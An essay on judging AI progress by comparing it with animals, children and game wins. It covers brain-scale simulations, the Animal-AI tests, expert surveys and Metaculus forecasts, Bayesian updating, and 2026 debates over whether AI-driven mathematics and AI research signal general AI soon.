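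Moravec's hardware forecast has been more accurate than his other predictions. He expected cheap machines of about human capacity in the 2020s, and in 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do roughly 80 trillion simple calculations a second, close to the 100 trillion he had estimated for human capacity. He had also hoped for a lizard-level robot that could do almost any simple chore by about 2010, but no such robot appeared, although the computing power was available. His calculation estimates how much computing power a good enough program would need, but doesn't help anyone write the program.

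### A tree instead of a ladder

In 1969, the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised colleagues who arranged living animals on a single scale from fish to human. The scale goes back to Aristotle, and evolution doesn't support it. As Dewey (2007) explains, cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats. The three lineages have evolved separately for millions of years, so a rat that became a little cleverer would not start to think like a cat.

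The objection matters for stage claims because their predictions of what comes next depend on the scale. A four-year-old normally turns five, but a mouse doesn't grow into a monkey, and monkeys didn't evolve from mice. Moravec partly answered this by comparing computers with the largest nervous systems of each geological period, which did grow over time. His comparison fairly describes one trend, but it doesn't imply that a machine with as much memory as an early mammal had neurons will behave like that mammal.

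Some psychologists defend a weaker kind of scale. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, argues that it is still useful to talk about improvement in evolution and to group animals into levels by the complexity of their behaviour. Grouping by ability is reasonable, but the groups may not follow the traditional order. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues group bees, lizards and dogs together because all three can learn by watching others of their kind. A smaller group, perhaps only humans and birds, can use causal reasoning to work out how to complete a task. Shevlin and colleagues recommend a profile of several abilities for each animal or machine instead of one rank.

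Low scores can mislead too. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) discusses the hypothesis that all vertebrates have comparable intellectual abilities once researchers allow for differences in senses, movement and motivation. In Zentall's tests, pigeons showed either the ability in question or biases like those of people. The hypothesis is bold, and pigeons are only one species. But if it's even partly right, some of the supposed gap in intelligence between species comes from giving animals tests that suit people.

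### IBM's cat

On November 18, 2009, IBM announced a simulation with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). Modha (2009), who led the work, wrote that it exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. It ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a real brain on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. The team had already announced simulations at 40% of mouse scale and at rat scale, and predicted that a human-scale simulation might run at nearly normal speed in 2019.

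The animals in these names indicate only the size of the simulation. Modha states in his announcement that the rat-scale simulation does not sniff cheese and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". The simulated neurons passed signals along in patterns that resembled recordings from real brains, which interested neuroscientists, but the model had no body and couldn't do anything a cat does. In one demonstration, a picture of the IBM logo triggered activity that spread through it, but Modha warns that the model was not learning the logo.

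Press reports made stronger claims. The trade magazine CRN reported in *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) that IBM had replicated the cortex of an average house cat. Discover reported in *IBM's Billion-Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* that the simulation had more brainpower than a cat.

Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland to simulate a rat's brain, sent IBM an open letter accusing Modha of mass deception. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that the model used "point neurons", which have no branches and follow the simplest possible equation. Markram also ranked the model against animals, saying that it didn't even reach the level of an ant, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009).

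Markram was right that a count of neurons reveals very little about what a simulation can do. But calling the work a "hoax" was unfair, because Modha had admitted before the announcement that the model was not as powerful functionally as a cat's brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". The work won a prize for high-performance computing, and by that standard it was impressive. Markram had made a bolder claim himself. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) quotes him as saying in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

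IEEE Spectrum pointed out that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. Philip Shiu and colleagues came close in 2024 with a model of the fly's whole brain, based on a map of its wiring. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons the fly needs to start feeding. The model had a little over 125,000 neurons, about one for every 8,000 in IBM's simulation, and they were the simple kind Markram had dismissed. It succeeded because of its wiring, which rankings by size don't take into account.

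### Training compute

The writer Jacob Cannell has defended a better version of the ladder, which ranks artificial networks and brains by how much computation they use while learning. An untrained computer scores zero however fast it is, so a graphics card no longer ranks highly on speed alone. Cannell argued in 2022 that this measure explains fairly well why some networks and brains can do more than others.

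For a rough version of the calculation, with round numbers that are not Cannell's, suppose that a cat's cortex has 10 trillion synapses and that each carries one signal a second. Over a year of about 30 million seconds, that comes to 3 × 10^20 operations. At the same rate, a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would perform about 10^23 over 30 years. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, a thousand times the cat's total and about three times the adult human's. But the signal rate is uncertain, and even a modest increase, to ten signals a second, would put the human ahead of GPT-3.

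AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by self-play alone, is a bigger problem for the ranking. By common estimates, its training took about as much computation as GPT-3's, yet GPT-3 could translate and write passable essays, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Training compute may predict how well a network learns what it is trained on, but how broad its abilities are depends on the training material.

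Some readers objected that animals are far more flexible than networks. Cannell replied that he was comparing overall capability and, ultimately, economic value, and wasn't claiming that a network would behave like the animal. He said a faithful model of a honeybee's brain might come after AGI, because nobody has much reason to pay for one. He added that networks already recognised images as well as the human visual cortex, and that language models matched the brain's language areas in most respects.

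The first part of this reply makes the claim safer but harder to check, since nobody can state the economic value of a cat's intelligence. The second part relies on tests that measure only some of the uses of vision. A cat uses its eyes to judge a jump, which is very different from naming the object in a photograph. But Cannell was right to expect that networks would keep becoming more useful as developers used more computation to train them, although that prediction did not depend on the comparison with cats.

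### LeCun's cat and Brooks's dog

Sceptics also compare AI with animals, to show how far machines have to go. Yann LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the leading AI systems were less intelligent than a house cat. He said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan, and he thought current AI lacked all four.

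In 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that a robot that seems "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" would arrive no earlier than 2048. The columnist Michael Hiltzik quotes his January 2026 verdict that many people think such robots already exist but "we are not at all there". Brooks wrote "not in my lifetime" for a robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old does. Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that this means not before 2050, and that he reviews all his forecasts every New Year's Day.

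LeCun's overall comparison is hard to test because the result depends on how much weight each ability gets. Models have since proved major conjectures, which no cat could do, but a cat can still land on a narrow shelf it has never seen before. His four abilities are easier to test separately. A researcher can hide food behind one of two screens and see whether a cat, or a robot, goes to the correct one a minute later.

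Brooks's forecast is better in one respect, because a single robot could prove it wrong before 2048. But it could also go unresolved, because it's unclear who would decide whether a robot seems as faithful as a dog. Owners might be generous, as Brooks's own law about overestimating machines predicts, and Brooks might be strict. He could fix this by listing what a dog does and how well, such as following a pointing finger, learning a new command within a few days and finding its way around a strange house.

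### The Animal-AI tests

Psychologists already have tests of this kind for animals, but it's hard to make one fair to several species. Shevlin and colleagues point out that the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection, only suits species with good eyesight. An octopus can pick up a tool with an arm, while a fish has to use its mouth. An animal that understands the problem may also fail because it can't resist grabbing at the food.

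Machines vary even more than animals, so Shevlin's colleague Matthew Crosby and others built a common setting for testing them, the Animal-AI environment. In this simulated arena with realistic physics, a program moves around and earns reward by reaching food. The tasks come from experiments on animals and include making a detour around a barrier and remembering food that has rolled out of sight. In the contest that began in 2019, programs could practise in a general playground but, much like animals in such experiments, had no experience of the test tasks.

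In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of these tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 programs from the contest. Both groups could find their way to food in simple arenas. The children did much better at detours, at remembering hidden food, and at working out where food must be by ruling out the other places. They also beat the contest's two best programs. Children and programs both did badly at tasks that required using objects as tools, possibly because these were hard to understand on a screen.

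This comparison is much fairer than the ones based on brain size, but it still can't show that a program has reached the level of any animal. No cat or crow has played in the simulated arena, and an animal that handles real barriers easily might not recognize one in a picture. The children also had the advantage of years of experience with solid objects, just as people who play Atari games already know about ladders and skulls.

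In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested general-purpose models in the same environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received pictures of the arena and replied with written commands to move and turn. They completed some tasks without special training, but the children did better. Those models are more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show how newer models would do in Animal-AI either, because ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and played on flat grids, while an agent in Animal-AI has to judge distance and keep track of objects it can no longer see.

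## From a game win to a date for general AI

People can also try to predict the date of general AI directly from a game win, without comparing the AI to children of a certain age or ranking it among animals. They have made such forecasts since the 1950s, so we can check how the older ones turned out.

### Chess and Go

In a November 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. Two of them were that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon and Newell didn't have a strong chess program at the time. Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that had proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. They expected the range of problems that machines could handle to keep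 growing until, "in a visible future", it matched the range of the human mind.

Chess took about forty years instead of the predicted ten. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and sixty-one years later they still can't. Deep Blue's win in 1997 didn't help predict when the rest of the 1957 vision would be achieved. Even a program that could hold a decent conversation took another 25 years.

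Experts were too pessimistic about Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional with a four-stone head start, guessed that a win without a head start was "maybe ten years" away. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, also recalls that many experts had expected to wait another decade. Slow progress had given them some reason to expect this. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first attempt at a Go program to 1968 and reports that programs had reached beginner level by 1987 and took about thirty more years to match the best human player.

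Specialists forecast the chess win about thirty years too early and the Go win about eight years too late, even though each forecast was about one well-defined event in their own field. General AI is not well defined, and nobody has seen it happen.

### What surveyed researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, seven of which involved playing games. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo's match. The table converts the median answers for those seven tasks to calendar dates and adds a mathematics competition for comparison.

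| Task in the 2016 survey | Forecast | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | mid-2019 | not by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | early 2020 | July 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video | mid-2022 | not by February 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | early 2023 | not by February 2023 |
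| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | early 2025 | March 2020 (disputed) |
| Match a novice at any new computer game within 10 minutes | late 2028 | not by February 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | early 2034 | not by February 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | early 2050 | November 2025 |

The dates for poker and Atari come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), and the 2023 verdicts come from Levermore (2023). In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90.

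Whether these tasks count as met depends heavily on their wording. AlphaStar, for example, hadn't beaten the very best StarCraft II players, and it received lists of units instead of video. Levermore counted the Atari task as unmet even in 2023, perhaps because the question says "all" games and Agent57 had played only the usual 57. The Go task requires a program to learn from about as many games as a person plays, which was roughly 50,000 for Lee, compared with perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo. It isn't a missed forecast of AlphaGo, which had already won.

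Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had come true by February 2023 and that the experts had expected about nine. The experts were right about the overall pace, but their forecasts were not much use for telling which tasks would come first. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

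The method of combining the answers also affects the forecast. Zhang and colleagues used a different method, which moved the forecast for Atari from early 2025 to late 2033.

If researchers had seen game wins as signs that general AI was close, a run of wins should have brought their forecasts forward. Between 2016 and 2022, programs beat professionals at poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In 2016, surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2022, the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had moved to 2047 in the next survey, a year later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Zhang's team also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey. By 2019 their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

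None of these dates should be taken very seriously, because the forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast put the 50% point 17 years away when respondents were asked to name the year, and 34 years away when they were asked to give probabilities for fixed years. That difference is larger than any shift a game win has caused in the researchers' forecast.

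### The Metaculus question

On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, made a game part of the test. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test like the one in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test
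- learn Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was still open in the second half of 2026, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts. The median date was then September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The date has moved back and forth. It was December 2026 in an older version of the question, a median of October 2027 in late October 2025, and June 2028 earlier in 2026.

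Models can settle famous conjectures, yet forecasters are still waiting for one to explore the pyramid in the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge, probably because of the limit on practice. An OpenAI program found all 24 rooms in some of its runs in 2018, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of what MEME used for its quickest results. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) did not concern general intelligence, and by August 2018 its forecasters expected success in June 2019. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than half an hour of practice, and an older forecast for it had a median of February 2026.

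The question may also be open because nobody has run all four tests on one system. The Loebner Prize hasn't taken place since 2019, and general-purpose models are rarely tested on 100 hours of an Atari game. Blockchain News reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, considered several of the conditions already met. Since a system has to meet all of them, the date depends on whichever condition is met last, which could easily be the one developers care about least.

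Other definitions of general AI give other dates, and those definitions also change. In 2023 Shane Legg defined AGI as AI that does better than a typical person at virtually all cognitive tasks, and suggested that sceptics had been raising the standard. Marcus replied that Legg had lowered it, since a year and a half earlier the two had agreed on a definition that also required human reliability and resourcefulness. If the definition can become stricter or looser after a win, the date can move later or earlier.

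### How far a win should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. In its odds form, it says:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that AGI will arrive within ten years, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A machine then wins at a difficult game. The forecaster thinks such a win had a 0.9 chance if AGI is that close and a 0.6 chance if it isn't. The odds become 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

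Another forecaster agrees with all of this except the 0.6, and uses 0.85 instead because they think engineers would probably have won the game anyway. The odds become 0.25 × 0.9/0.85, or about 0.265, and the probability rises only to about 21%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but they show where the two forecasters disagree. Both expect machines to win games if AGI is close, but they differ on how likely such wins are if AGI is still far off. The table keeps the 20% and the 0.9 and changes only this second probability.

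| Chance of the win if AGI is not near | After a win | After no win |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.85 | 21% | 14% |

It is easy to forget that a person who would become much more confident after a win must become much less confident if the win doesn't come. Anyone who thought a program becoming chess champion would be strong evidence for general AI should have lowered their estimate throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

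Most of the earlier evidence about narrow systems concerns the second probability. Hofstadter's old view of chess implied that it was very low, but Deep Blue showed that it was high. The shortcuts in the Atari agents and the separate networks for each of Ataraxos's games also raise it, because they show how a system can win with little that would be useful elsewhere.

A win that comes earlier than expected can be more informative than one that comes on schedule. By 2014 nearly everyone expected a machine to win at Go eventually, whatever happened with AGI, so a win alone justified only a small update. But it took two years instead of the expected ten, which was good evidence that deep learning combined with search was stronger than experts had realised, though weaker evidence about when a machine would be able to do everything else.

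March 2026 marked ten years since AlphaGo's match. Whether AGI had arrived by then is disputed. Chen and colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 that it had, and their critics disagreed. Either way, a single outcome couldn't show whether 21% or 27% had been the better forecast.

### What passed from AlphaGo to later systems

The best reason to lower the second probability is that the methods behind the win later worked on other problems. If general AI needs a certain technique, and a game win is the first proof that the technique works, the win is a sign of progress even if the winning program can do nothing else.

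Google DeepMind has told the story this way, most recently for the tenth anniversary of the match. Hassabis writes that as soon as AlphaGo won, he knew the technology was ready for science. This is a company's retrospective account of its own success, so it naturally emphasises what the systems have in common. It is more useful to look at which parts passed from each system to the next.

AlphaGo's networks first learned to imitate moves from games between human experts, then improved by playing against themselves. A search looked ahead through the moves the networks suggested. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and started from random play. AlphaZero kept that design and removed what was specific to Go, so the same method could learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from the rules alone.

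AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics in 2024. Statements in a formal proof language replaced board positions, proof steps replaced moves, and software checked whether the proofs were correct. According to Hassabis, AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, although some problems took days.

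Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, kept less of AlphaGo's method. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained one, R1. It used reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had with AlphaGo, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's kind of search but couldn't make it work well, partly because a text can continue in many more ways than a game of Go. OpenAI and Google have published much less about their training. Hassabis says only that Gemini's gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad used an approach inspired by AlphaGo, and that the latest Gemini models use some of its techniques.

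| System | Learned first from | Reward for | Looks ahead by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | human games | winning | yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | nothing but the rules | winning | yes |
| AlphaProof (2024) | language and formal mathematics | proofs that pass a checker | yes |
| R1 (2025) | a vast amount of text | correct answers | no |

The parts in the first column matter most for generality. A reasoning model can discuss law and write a recipe because it first learned from an enormous range of text, and AlphaGo contributed nothing to that stage. Reinforcement learning then made the model much better at solving problems. Training by imitation first and reward second is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaZero, whose great advance was learning without human examples.

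Engineers can apply a general method to many tasks by training a new system for each one, while a general system can do many tasks itself. AlphaZero's method was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess couldn't play Go. Hassabis makes a similar distinction when he calls the company's scientific models, including the protein-folding program AlphaFold, "highly specialized" and says that the biggest problems need general systems.

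AlphaGo provided real evidence, but mostly about tasks that, like Go, have clear steps and a reliable way to check the result, such as mathematics with a proof checker. Researchers surveyed in 2016, just after AlphaGo's win, still put the Putnam competition 34 years away and publishable mathematical research 43 years away. They learned too little from Go about mathematics, and learning more from it about general AI would not have corrected that mistake.

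### The missing alarm

Even if each win deserves only a small update, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against ignoring them all in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful less because it reveals a fire than because it makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that no result in AI would do the same for AGI. Each time a machine passed a milestone, respectable people would be able to explain why it didn't count.

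He also described a conference at which well-known researchers said that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. The researchers had evidently not based their confidence that AGI was far off on a detailed picture of what AI could soon do.

The arithmetic supports part of this warning. Suppose ten results each multiply the odds by 1.2. One result moves a 20% forecast only to 23%, a change that is easy to dismiss. All ten together move it to 61%, but someone who dismisses each one stays at 20%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the results are separate pieces of evidence. AlphaZero's mastery of chess did not much surprise anyone who already knew about AlphaGo Zero, so counting it as a full second result would overstate the evidence.

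Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm for AGI is a reason to prepare before people agree that it is near. The argument applies equally whether AGI is five years away or fifty, so it doesn't make any particular game win a sign that AGI is close. Forecasters may be less tempted to dismiss every result if they write down in advance which results would change their forecast, and by how much.

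In November 2026, many forecasters did shorten their timelines at about the same time, in response to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the changes were in the right direction but that people should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend. This fits Yudkowsky's description quite well, because a respected outside group made it easier to say what the evidence had already suggested.

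### From mathematics to a date

People now cite progress in mathematics in these arguments, as they once cited chess and Go. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update".

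Researchers surveyed in the autumn of 2023 thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open problem without help, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, in October 2026, OpenAI's system solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

A surprise in one area shows that forecasters misunderstood that area, but it takes another argument to extend the correction to other areas. The same researchers had put machines that beat people at every task 24 years away. If they had been wrong by the same factor of nine about that, the machines would have arrived in less than three years, by the middle of 2026. That date has passed without them. The 2016 survey also erred in both directions, too early on Angry Birds and far too late on the Putnam.

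*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) connects success in mathematics to general AI through AI research. It argues that AI progressed quickly in mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and that much of AI research is similar, since a laboratory can measure whether a new training recipe produces a better model. If AI can do that research, it can help to remove its own remaining weaknesses. Patel doesn't claim that a model which can do mathematics must be generally intelligent. He describes GPT-6 as narrow, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

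He also has evidence from outside mathematics. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the previous year's rate on well-defined tasks, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will begin to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

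Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the mathematical results are real, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that the feedback loop would run for long, because better AI would have to keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%.

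Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam. Twenty years ago, many people would have considered such an AI generally intelligent. Erdil would take it as almost no evidence that full automation is closer, because he expects it to happen even if full automation is more than a decade away. In terms of Bayes' rule, he thinks this achievement is about as likely if full automation is far off as if it is near.

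Several of the objections to game wins don't apply when a model solves an open problem in mathematics. No person had solved the problem, so critics can't say that the human baseline was weak, and they can't say that the organisers removed the hard part of the rules. The model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, although some of the earlier, smaller results turned out to be closely related to published work. The systems also aren't narrow in the way that Deep Blue was, since people use GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

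Other objections apply to mathematics almost unchanged. Proof checking gives mathematics the same kind of reliable score that made Go suitable for self-play, but most work has no such score. Patel discussed this in June with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, and one topic was that it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one. Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance also still holds. A person who had solved a Millennium Prize problem could certainly learn to edit a video, but we can't assume the same of an AI that had solved one.

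Bar-Hillel's complaint that researchers solve the easy problems first and mistake the rest for a few details has a modern version. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI has begun to automate proof but shows very little sign yet of being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He adds that this weakness would matter less in AI research, where laboratories want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. That is plausible for improving a known measure of progress, but less clear for deciding what to measure. As Cindy Wu objected on X, turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat is a large part of the work.

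One measure Patel offered in reply was how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, which he regards as one of the main remaining differences between people and AI. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen rapidly, which suggests that this difference is already shrinking, at least for small puzzle games in which nothing moves until the player does.

The largest difference from games is that a model that does AI research can help people build a better AI, which a Go program can't do. This feedback loop gives Patel's forecast a cause as well as a correlation, and Erdil disputes it. It also makes the forecast testable. Patel expects such models to fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years, into a single year. If models reach the level of the best human researchers and AI progress over the following year is much like that of the year before, Erdil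 will have been right about the feedback loop, even if the models have proved many conjectures by then.
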